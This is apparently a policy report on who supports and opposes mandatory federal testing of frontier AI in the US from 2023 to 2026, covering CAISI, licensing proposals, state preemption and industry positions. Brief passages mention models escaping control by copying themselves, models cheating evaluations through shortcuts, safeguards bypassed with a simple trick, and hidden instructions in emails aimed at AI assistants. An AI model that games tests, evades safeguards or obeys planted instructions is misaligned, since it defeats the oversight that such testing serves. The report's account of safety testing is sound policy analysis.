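# Who supports and who opposes mandatory federal testing of advanced AI in the United States, 2023–2026

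## What mandatory federal testing would require, and who argues about it

Under mandatory federal testing, United States law would require frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, to be tested for dangerous abilities. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Bills usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them or by how much the developer spends. The developer, an independent assessor or a government agency could do the testing.

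As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law requiring federal testing of advanced AI. A small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In practice, the government may already require more than the law does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. People have argued since 2023 about whether Congress should make testing compulsory and whether officials should be able to stop a release.

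### What a dangerous-capability test does

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, or could escape human control. The office is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the office's latest name and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the office concentrates on. Testers cannot let a model cause the harm, so they give it a substitute task. For cyberattacks, they might give it a replica of a company's network and count how often it breaks in. For biology, they might give it laboratory problems that stop novices and compare its answers with an expert's.

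Testers often want the model without its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, because safeguards can fail and a thief who steals the model can remove them. Developers frequently supply such versions, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A second round of testing with the safeguards on shows how hard it is to access the model's harmful capabilities.

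A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Breaking into the replica network shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the testers had too little time or gave it poor instructions. High scores can also mislead, because a model can find a shortcut to the answer. The office's research blog has a post on cheating in evaluations.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with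 officials, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The score therefore affects who gets the model first, but it does not determine whether the public gets it, because the scheme is voluntary and, by its own terms, the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

### Degrees of obligation

A legislature can attach very different duties to the same test. The lightest duty is to publish a safety policy that states which dangers the developer looks for, how it looks for them, and what result would make it withhold a model. The developer writes its own rules, but the government can punish it for publishing nothing or, in a stricter version, for not following what it published.

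Self-testing with disclosure adds a duty to run tests and report the results to the public or a regulator. California's 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), falls roughly into this category. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies powers to check companies' claims. The report argues that while knowledge is limited, acting too early may entrench bad methods and acting too late may leave people exposed, but disclosure at least produces evidence for the next law. The weakness of this approach is that the company that wants to release the model also designs the test.

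If the law required independent audits, an outside body would inspect the developer's tests and safety practices, and might repeat some of the tests. Several bills would have the government approve private bodies to do this, called independent verification organisations. The value of an audit depends partly on who picks and pays the auditor, and on whether the auditor can use the model or only read paperwork.

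The next step up is government testing without power to block a release. The law would require developers to give officials the model beforehand, and the officials could advise and warn. CAISI already does this testing by agreement with developers; a statute would make it mandatory. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and described the resulting product improvements as voluntary. Testing can be useful even without a veto, because an agency that learns in February what a model due for release in March can do to hospital software has a few weeks to get the software patched.

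If government testing includes the power to block, an official can forbid or suspend a release when the danger is too great, but someone has to define how much danger is too much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with cars. The federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and also sets national safety standards. Frontier models have been tested without such standards, and test results are a poor basis for blocking a release when no pass mark has been set.

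Full licensing, or pre-approval, prohibits anyone from releasing, or in some versions even training, a model above some threshold until a public authority gives permission. American drug companies are subject to this kind of rule.

Real bills mix these duties. Of the three under consideration in December 2026, Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a licensing regime, the SAFE AI Act as testing by government evaluators inside the companies, and the FRONTIER Act as a scheme of independent verifiers with no binding federal safety standards. All three would still let the government block a dangerous model.

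### One model under six rules

Suppose a developer has announced that it will release a new model on 1 March. In one case, testers find in mid-February that the model can break into a replica of a hospital network without human help when its safeguards are off, and that a simple trick gets past the safeguards. In the other case, testers have found no problems by 1 March, but the biological tests are only half done.

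| Duty in law | The test finds a serious problem | The tests are unfinished on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | The developer consults its own policy. Release is lawful unless the law binds the developer to a promise to hold back such a model. | The model ships, unless the developer made a binding promise to finish first. |
| Self-testing with disclosure | The developer may release the model but must report the finding. | The developer waits, or ships with an incomplete report if the law allows one. |
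| Independent audit | The auditor records the finding and the developer's response. The developer may still release. | The model ships if audits follow a yearly calendar, and waits if the law demands an audit of each model. |
| Government testing, no power to block | Officials warn the developer and can alert hospitals. The developer decides. | The model ships once the period of government access ends. |
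| Government testing, power to block | Officials can order the developer to hold the model, and may have to defend the order in court. | The model ships unless officials issue an order, and an unfinished test may not be sufficient grounds for one. |
| Full licence | The model stays in the laboratory until the developer fixes the problem and obtains approval. | The model stays in the laboratory. |

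Unless the government has the power to block a release, the developer decides whether to release a model that testing finds dangerous. Lighter requirements, such as reporting test results, can still create legal risk, because if a company reports a danger and releases the model anyway, any hospital that later sues it can use the report as evidence.

A power to block and a licensing requirement have much the same effect when tests find a danger, but they differ when the tests are late. Under a power to block, a developer can release the model unless the agency has acted, whereas a developer who needs a licence must wait, whether or not the model is dangerous. Much of the dispute over licensing is about this difference, which is shown in the last column of the table. To narrow it, a licensing law can treat sixty days of official silence as approval, or a blocking law can forbid release until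 the tests are complete.

The example also assumes that the developer could withdraw the model afterwards, which is true if the model runs only on the developer's own computers. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and once copies are circulating, an order to withdraw it on 5 March achieves very little. For such models, only a power that officials can use before release helps much.

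### The testing body and its names

A law that requires government testing needs an agency to do it, and the obvious candidate has had three names in three years. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST, in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) promoted the new body as "pro-innovation". Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with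 "Super Intelligence" in their writing, and the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still write CAISI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order's uneven results.

The institute's work changed less than its names. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, as MacKenzie reported on the group's website. According to the Associated Press report, the institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director and was no longer publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White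 House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise the findings, while others expect it to bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House outright. Congress could settle the institute's position by statute. A June 2026 draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would do so and rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

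Supporters of government testing would have to work with this office or create another. An agency of this size could hold up a whole industry, especially under a licensing law.

### Why state law keeps coming up

Federal law can override state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Congress could require testing without preempting state law, and vice versa, but the two are debated together because the states acted first. California passed SB 53, and Ziosi and colleagues count similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A developer that sells across the country would rather follow one set of rules than several, so people who want a strong federal duty can offer limits on state law in return for federal testing, and this bargain recurs in the debate.

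The value of the bargain depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling for state requirements. If a state requires an independent audit and Congress then requires only self-testing with disclosure, a federal floor would leave the audit requirement in place. A ceiling would remove it, so the new federal safety law would leave the developer with less to do than before.

Proposals in 2026 differed on whether federal rules should replace state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of AI. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, combined independent audits with uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced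 AI* (2026). By November, one sponsor of the SAFE AI Act was promising "a floor – not a ceiling" in a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### The six camps

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". That phrase could describe a company willing to publish a safety policy, one willing to accept a licence, or one that mainly wants a federal law to displace California's. Even "mandatory testing" can mean tests that developers run on themselves. Comparing positions requires more detail, such as Schiff's call for a law requiring independent monitors inside all of the companies.

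Six camps have done most of the arguing. Frontier developers want national rules they can work with, but the obligations they accept have changed. They accepted licensing in 2023, opposed binding federal rules in 2025, and accepted mandatory testing on their own terms in 2026. Technology trade associations want CAISI to test models by agreement and oppose compulsory review before release. Venture investors and open-source developers, led by the firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), want the law to punish harmful uses of AI but not restrict the building of models. They expect licensing to protect large companies from startups, which a16z calls "Little Tech".

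Security think tanks want the government to find out how a model could help a hacker or a weapon-maker before an adversary does. Civil-rights and accountability groups want tests for harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination in hiring, credit, housing, health care and policing. Safety advocates want a binding requirement to test for catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage that a model materially contributes to. Many of them also want an authority that can stop a release.

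## 2023: frontier developers ask for licences

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation, according to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Over the next ten weeks, Microsoft endorsed Altman's proposal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that models be required to pass tests before release. The three companies disagreed about which models to cover and who should judge them, and IBM and Google did not want a new AI regulator.

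### OpenAI's licensing agency

Altman's written testimony was more cautious than what he said at the hearing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Registration is a much lighter duty than licensing, because the company does not have to wait for approval. Under his proposal, companies would test such models internally and externally before release and publish the results, and a wide range of experts would help keep the standards up to date.

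Altman took a firmer position when senators questioned him. Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether Altman's tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. When Graham proposed that the agency should also be able to take a licence away, Altman said it "clearly" should.

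Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that his first step was an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforce safety standards. According to a transcript on HygoNews, his second step was to centre those standards on dangerous-capability tests that a model had to pass before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Third, experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the thresholds.

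According to GeekWire (2023), Altman wanted the oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. He told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release, and had let a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. Since OpenAI had already done this kind of testing, the main change for it under a licence would have been that an outside body could refuse permission.

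Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out a longer-term plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed a model. Companies could first adopt parts of the plan voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law, before the international agency was set up.

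The three founders also said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and that the risks of existing systems seemed to them comparable to those of other internet technologies. This fits poorly with Altman's answer to Graham, who had asked about the tools OpenAI was then creating. OpenAI most likely wanted licences for the next generations of models, its own and its competitors', but not for anything then on sale. Neither the testimony nor the post gave a number for the threshold, so nobody could have said in 2023 whether a particular model would need a licence.

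### Microsoft's licences for models and data centres

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023), on 25 May. The plan endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new regulator to run the scheme. Because of the investment, Microsoft's support was hardly independent, but its plan gave far more detail on how the scheme would work.

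The plan divided the industry into three layers, each with a different kind of rule. The top layer is applications, such as a bank's program for deciding on mortgages. The law already forbids the bank to discriminate, with or without AI, so Microsoft saw little need for new rules there and wanted existing agencies to hire people who understood the technology. The middle layer is the models. Developers would need a licence both to train and to deploy a small class of "highly capable" models. They would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous abilities, have internal and external experts test it extensively before release, stop for checks along the way, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

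Microsoft went further than Altman had by also proposing licences for operators of the bottom layer, the data centres where developers test or run these models. To get a licence, an operator would have to show adequate cybersecurity, physical security and safety systems. The purpose was enforcement, because a developer can easily move a finished model across a border but needs a very large and conspicuous machine to train one. The supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed GPT-4 had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. A licensed operator could check which customers were using that much computing power and report suspiciously large training runs to the regulator.

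Microsoft runs such data centres and sells access to them, so the scheme would have regulated its business but also required developers to use approved suppliers. The company said that other firms could qualify, including developers that built their own facilities. The blueprint does not address whether small developers could afford to build them.

Microsoft called the computing power used in training a workable but imperfect measure of what a model can do, and one unlikely to stay useful as algorithms improve. It proposed starting with a computing threshold and quickly replacing it with one based on capabilities. A capability threshold would track the danger better, but a company cannot know before training whether its model will cross it.

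### Anthropic's tests without a licence

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, concentrating on what he called medium-term risks, those two to three years away (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the hard steps in making a biological weapon that textbooks and search engines do not explain. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued at the same rate, models would be able to supply all of them within two to three years.

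Amodei argued for acting early mainly because of the rate of progress. He estimated that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient annually. Together, these figures imply that effective computing power grew roughly six to twenty times a year. Congress would take a year or more to write a law, and by then the technology would be quite different. The biological forecast is harder to assess. Anthropic understandably gave the senators only a coarse summary of its study, and extrapolating from a partial ability to a complete one assumes that the remaining steps are no harder for a model than the first.

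Amodei recommended that the United States secure its chips and trained models against theft, require testing and auditing, and fund research into how to test. He said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release, with national-security dangers given priority. He compared this with the rules for cars and aircraft. The companies' voluntary promises already included such testing, he noted, but legislation could make it compulsory for all models and forbid the release of those that failed. He acknowledged that, given how hard AI systems are to control, strict standards might slow development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome".

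Amodei's recommendations do not use the word licence. Requiring a model to pass a test before release is in practice close to licensing, though, if someone other than the developer judges the results. Amodei suggested that NIST oversee the process because it specialises in measurement. But NIST writes standards and does not regulate companies, and he did not say who would stop a developer from releasing a model that failed.

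He raised a second difficulty himself. The science of testing AI was in its infancy, and it was hard to learn everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it widely. A compulsory test would therefore have let some dangerous models through. But even a weak test would have caught some, so this difficulty supports his third recommendation more than it undermines his second.

### The argument for regulating models before anyone uses them

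*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that July, made the fullest case for licensing. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, researchers from universities and think tanks, and two people from a law firm. According to an opening note, the authors do not all endorse every claim, and their employers need not endorse any. The paper therefore shows what policy specialists at some of the companies were prepared to argue, but it cannot be taken as a company position, and Google's stated policy was rather different.

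Most proposed rules for AI applied when a hospital or a police force put a system to use. The paper gave three reasons why the law should apply earlier, while a developer was still building a general-purpose model.

One argument was that dangerous abilities can arise without anybody noticing. A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more data and computing power, but particular skills had sometimes appeared abruptly, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that other researchers disputed how real these jumps were. The argument does not depend on them, because people also discover new abilities after a model's release. Telling a model to reason step by step had improved its results considerably, and a model can do more once it has a search engine or a calculator.

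"Frontier AI Regulation" also described a "deployment safety problem", the difficulty of preventing a model from causing harm once it is in use. Users find ways around a model's safeguards. An attacker can, for example, hide instructions in an email for an AI assistant to follow. The same request is also often harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and the model cannot identify who is asking.

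Finally, models can spread to people who could not have built them, because the most advanced models in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run. Many more people could therefore misuse one than could build one. Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. In March a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that later research suggested such imitations fell short of the original. The leak is better evidence of this spread, because anyone who copied the parameters had the model itself.

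The paper therefore concluded that regulating hospitals and banks would miss the people most likely to cause a catastrophe, because criminals and hostile governments do not answer to a sector regulator. It argued that the state would have to regulate developers, and would need three building blocks to do so.

Regulation would need safety standards, which developers, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives would write together, and the paper proposed a first set. A developer would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it did what people intended, and would invite outside experts to examine it. The results would determine the terms of release, and the developer would repeat a lighter assessment afterwards, perhaps every three months. A developer might release a model that seemed safe but left notable doubts, and monitor it closely for a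 year. If a model had severe risks that the developer could not confidently control, the developer should keep it in the laboratory and consider deleting it.

Regulators would also need to know what was happening inside the companies. The paper discusses mandatory reporting, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers, along with precautions to protect the regulator's files from theft.

To make companies comply, the paper described voluntary certification as useful but probably insufficient. A supervisory authority could investigate and fine companies, but only after they had broken the rules. A licence would require approval in advance, as it does for banks. The state could require a licence only to release a model, or also to develop one. The argument for licensing development was that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use new models internally for some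 time before selling them.

"Frontier AI Regulation" was much more guarded about licences than Altman had been. It supported licensing only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other methods seemed inadequate. It warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and called for better standards and a competent regulator first. As an example of how a law might define which models it covered, the paper used a threshold of 10^26 calculations in training, probably more than anyone had yet used. It also acknowledged that its proposal could slow useful innovation, drive companies abroad, concentrate power in the firms that held licences, give governments a tool to abuse, or lead to regulatory capture, which investors and open-source developers would soon make their main objection.

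### IBM and Google prefer existing regulators

IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, testified alongside Altman at the May hearing and disagreed with him. She asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The law would define which uses were high-risk and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and, for the riskier uses, assess how their systems performed on tests for bias and other effects on the public.

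Graham asked IBM's witness the same two questions he had asked Altman. She did not think the country needed an AI agency, saying existing regulators could build on what they had. When he asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools, she said, "Some of them, potentially, yes," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. IBM therefore opposed an agency more firmly than it opposed licensing. Gary Marcus, a New York University scientist and the third witness, agreed with Altman on the need for an agency and wanted independent scientists to examine models before release, in something like a clinical trial.

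Google's position was close to IBM's. In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, it asked for a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which NIST would supply technical guidance and the existing regulators of medicine, finance and other fields would apply it. It argued against a single "Department of AI". A Google white paper in May had urged governments to have sectoral regulators update their rules. Microsoft quoted that advice with approval, but only for applications, such as a bank's mortgage program. The two companies disagreed about how to regulate the underlying models.

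IBM and Google had the stronger argument on mortgages, because a banking regulator already knows what unlawful lending looks like and a general AI agency would have to learn. Their approach is much less convincing for the dangers that worried Amodei. If someone uses a chatbot to help design a pathogen, no bank or hospital is involved, so no sector regulator has authority over the user. A government could still prosecute the user afterwards, or require laboratories that sell DNA to screen their orders, a measure Anderljung and colleagues also recommended. But only the developer can test the model before the user has it. A government could have adopted both approaches, and Microsoft tried to combine them in its blueprint.

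### What Washington did with the offer

The White House moved first because it could act without Congress. On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have their most powerful future models tested internally and externally before release for biological, cyber and other dangers. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft and to share information about risks. Google could sign without giving up its objection to a new regulator, and IBM joined a second group of signatories in September. None of the companies promised to hold back a model that did badly in the tests, and the White House had no legal means of enforcing the promises they made.

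In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chairman and senior Republican of the subcommittee that had heard testimony from Altman and Amodei, published a framework for a law, an outline of about a page without statutory text. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to test their models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants.

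The senators' framework was close to what Altman and Microsoft had asked for, with one large difference. It covered GPT-4 by name, although that product was already on sale and OpenAI had wanted to leave existing systems alone. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the framework when he testified that month. In Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, he wrote that it included many of the principles he favoured, including accountability for both developing and deploying AI, and that he hoped the senators would make more room for AI's opportunities, especially in government services. The framework did not become law.

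President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 created the first binding federal duty on frontier developers. Using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, he ordered companies to tell the government about their plans to train very large models, how they protected those models, and how the models had done in safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 calculations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had offered as an example in July. Microsoft's Brad Smith described the order as a further step forward, and Google expected its existing practices to fit the order's principles. The order added little burden for the developers, who had promised in July to run such tests, and it did not let officials refuse a release. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had all asked for stricter rules.

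### What the companies had endorsed by the end of 2023

| Company | Which models | Which authority | Power to refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Those above a capability threshold, probably higher than any model then on sale | A new federal agency, and eventually an international one | Yes. A model must pass set tests, and the agency can revoke a licence. |
| Microsoft | A small class of highly capable models, and the data centres that test or run them | A new regulator | Yes. Developers need a licence to train and to deploy. |
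| Anthropic | New and more powerful models, with the option of testing all models | NIST, with help from other agencies | In effect. A model must pass before release, but Amodei named no enforcer. |
| IBM | High-risk uses, and perhaps some models | Existing regulators | Possibly, for some tools. |
| Google | Uses, sector by sector | Existing regulators, with guidance from NIST | No AI licence proposed. |

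None of the five had endorsed a bill, stated a numerical threshold or specified a failing test score, and OpenAI's written offer of "licensing or registration" allowed it to accept registration alone. Still, the three companies that asked for new federal rules had publicly accepted that a model should not go on sale if it failed a safety test, and two of them had accepted a regulator with the power to block its sale. Two years later, Altman returned to the Senate and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

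## 2023–2024: investors and open-source developers argue against licensing

Three weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the investor Marc Andreessen accused AI executives, without naming any, of wanting rules that would shut out their competitors. His firm, a16z, stood to lose money if licences kept the startups it invests in out of the market. Over the next eighteen months, investors, open-source developers and some academics argued against pre-approval. They often combined arguments that depend on different facts, and exempting small companies from a law would address only some of these arguments.

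### Licences as protection from rivals

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) explained the demand for AI regulation with a story economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists supported the 1920s ban on alcohol because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and bootleggers made fortunes by selling it illegally. Andreessen wrote that the Baptists in the AI debate honestly fear a catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more inside a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He thought the bootleggers usually get the law they want, using the Baptists as cover.

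This outcome is usually called regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape a rule so that it protects them from competitors. A licence suits that purpose better than most rules do. A newcomer has to pass an examination before it can sell anything, whereas a company that already sells a frontier model has the staff, test results and income to satisfy an examiner, and may have helped write the examination.

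Andreessen's main example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, but their size does not show that Dodd-Frank helped them, because the biggest banks were already growing before the law and several absorbed failing rivals during the crisis.

Regulatory capture can also happen without cynicism. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attributes it to lawmakers who know little about AI and turn for advice to the firms they mean to regulate. Something similar had already happened with "Frontier AI Regulation", which staff of three AI companies helped to write.

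There is some evidence of mixed motives at OpenAI. In March 2023, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for keeping the details of GPT-4 secret (quoted in Fortune, 2023), though he was not discussing licences. The libertarian magazine Reason applied the bootlegger story directly to Altman, but acknowledged that nobody could know whether he was being altruistic.

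Even if he was not, his argument could still be correct. A company can profit from a safety rule that the public needs, as a maker of smoke alarms does. Andreessen accepted the general point, writing that it was not enough to impugn people's motives and that their arguments deserved an answer on the merits. His own arguments deserve the same. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, noted how much a16z had given to political committees and dismissed its programme as self-interest. That is a reason to check the programme carefully, but it does not refute it. Knowing who stands to gain is most useful for deciding what to check, which for a licence means who writes the tests, who sits on the board that grants permission, and whether a new entrant can appeal.

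### The same compliance bill at two companies

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, testers and secure computers however many customers it has. Andreessen made this point in a podcast that Fortune (2023) reported on in July, arguing that large companies can afford many lawyers to work through a compliance checklist and startups cannot. Mark Surman of Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned group behind the Firefox browser, has quite different politics but reached a similar conclusion. In a statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, he warned that restrictive licensing would make a few dominant companies the gatekeepers of AI, though he also wanted regulation that protected people from harm.

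Some invented numbers show how much the argument depends on the design of the law. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. A startup spends $20 million a year in total, a challenger trying to reach the frontier spends $500 million, and an established frontier developer spends $5 billion. In the second version of the law, the duty applies only to companies that spend at least $400 million.

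| | Startup | Challenger | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $20 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Compliance bill, no exemption | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Share of spending | 25% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Compliance bill, with exemption | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Share of spending | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |

The startup pays nothing under the exemption. Without the exemption, its burden would be 250 times the frontier developer's and might well close the company. The challenger's burden is still ten times the frontier developer's, but 1% of spending is unlikely to decide whether it competes.

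These figures exclude the cost of waiting for approval. If an agency takes six months to review the challenger's finished model, the challenger spends another $250 million before its first sale, while the frontier developer can keep selling last year's model. Slow licensing can therefore protect incumbents even when the paperwork is cheap. Requiring developers to test their models without making them wait for approval would avoid most of this cost.

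The size of the cost matters too. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article mostly by Stanford researchers, cites a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That is more than twice the challenger's yearly spending and about 23% of the frontier developer's. The comparison probably exaggerates the cost of regulation, because a drug company spends much of that money on discovering the drug and on candidates that fail. But people who propose "an FDA for AI" should say how much of the FDA's process they want to copy.

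### Regulating use instead of development

Andreessen dismissed most of the dangers attributed to AI, including the danger that it would decide to kill people. He accepted that it would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but he proposed dealing with this by enforcing existing law. He argued that breaking into the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he knew of no proposed misuse of AI that was legal. If someone found one, he said, the government could ban that use. He also wanted AI to be used to defend against these harms.

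The firm turned this outlook into a political programme on 5 July 2024. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) promised to support politicians of either party who supported startups and to oppose those who did not. They said large companies were trying to stop startups from following them, and complained that agencies were being encouraged to treat AI as harshly as they had treated cryptocurrency. The agenda is mainly about startups' access to markets, banks and buyers, and gives no rule for distinguishing the use of AI from its development.

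Four months later, on 1 November 2024, the two founders of a16z published a version of that rule in a joint statement with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft was a surprising partner because it had proposed licences in 2023. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends rules that focus on "the application and misuse of technology". It also recommends that governments regulate only where the benefits exceed the costs, and count the burden on startups among the costs. The statement acknowledges that the two companies might not agree on everything and does not mention licences. Microsoft had not publicly renounced its earlier plan, but the plan and the joint statement are hard to reconcile.

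The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this position a technical basis in March 2024 by arguing that safety is not a property of a model. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). A persuasive email may be an advertisement or a fraud, and the model that drafts it has access only to the request.

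Supporters of licensing had started from the same fact but concluded that the law should regulate developers. Both inferences are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how much harm the worst use could do. In cases of fraud or discriminatory hiring tools, a court can order compensation for the victim and punish the offender, which deters others. Prosecution works badly if one use could kill thousands of people, or if the user is a foreign intelligence service that no American court can reach.

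Andreessen placed great weight on defence. Defenders can prepare for a new model only if someone tests it before release. The argument for regulating how AI is used is therefore a much stronger objection to a licence than to a test whose results go to the people who patch software and screen DNA orders.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the model, suspend a user or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. If the law holds developers responsible for what later users do, or requires them to be able to shut a model down, no developer can comply and still publish the weights. Such a rule would end open release and leave closed models on sale, even if its wording were the same for everyone.

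Open-source developers thought that licensing would make AI less safe. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (October 2023) accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case for Meta's Llama models in July 2024. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, by a group including Susan Athey of Stanford, added that open models would bring large economic gains at very low cost. The economists expected national-security agencies to continue dealing with malicious use while disrupting open source as little as possible.

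The strength of the open-source objection depends on what the law requires. A developer can test an open-weight model before release and report the results as easily as it can for a closed one. A required pass mark could be harder for an open model to meet. Since users can remove its safeguards, a fair examiner would test it without them, and it could fail where an equally capable closed model passed. Open-source developers see this as discrimination, but it could also accurately reflect the difference in risk, because the closed model's owner can still intervene.

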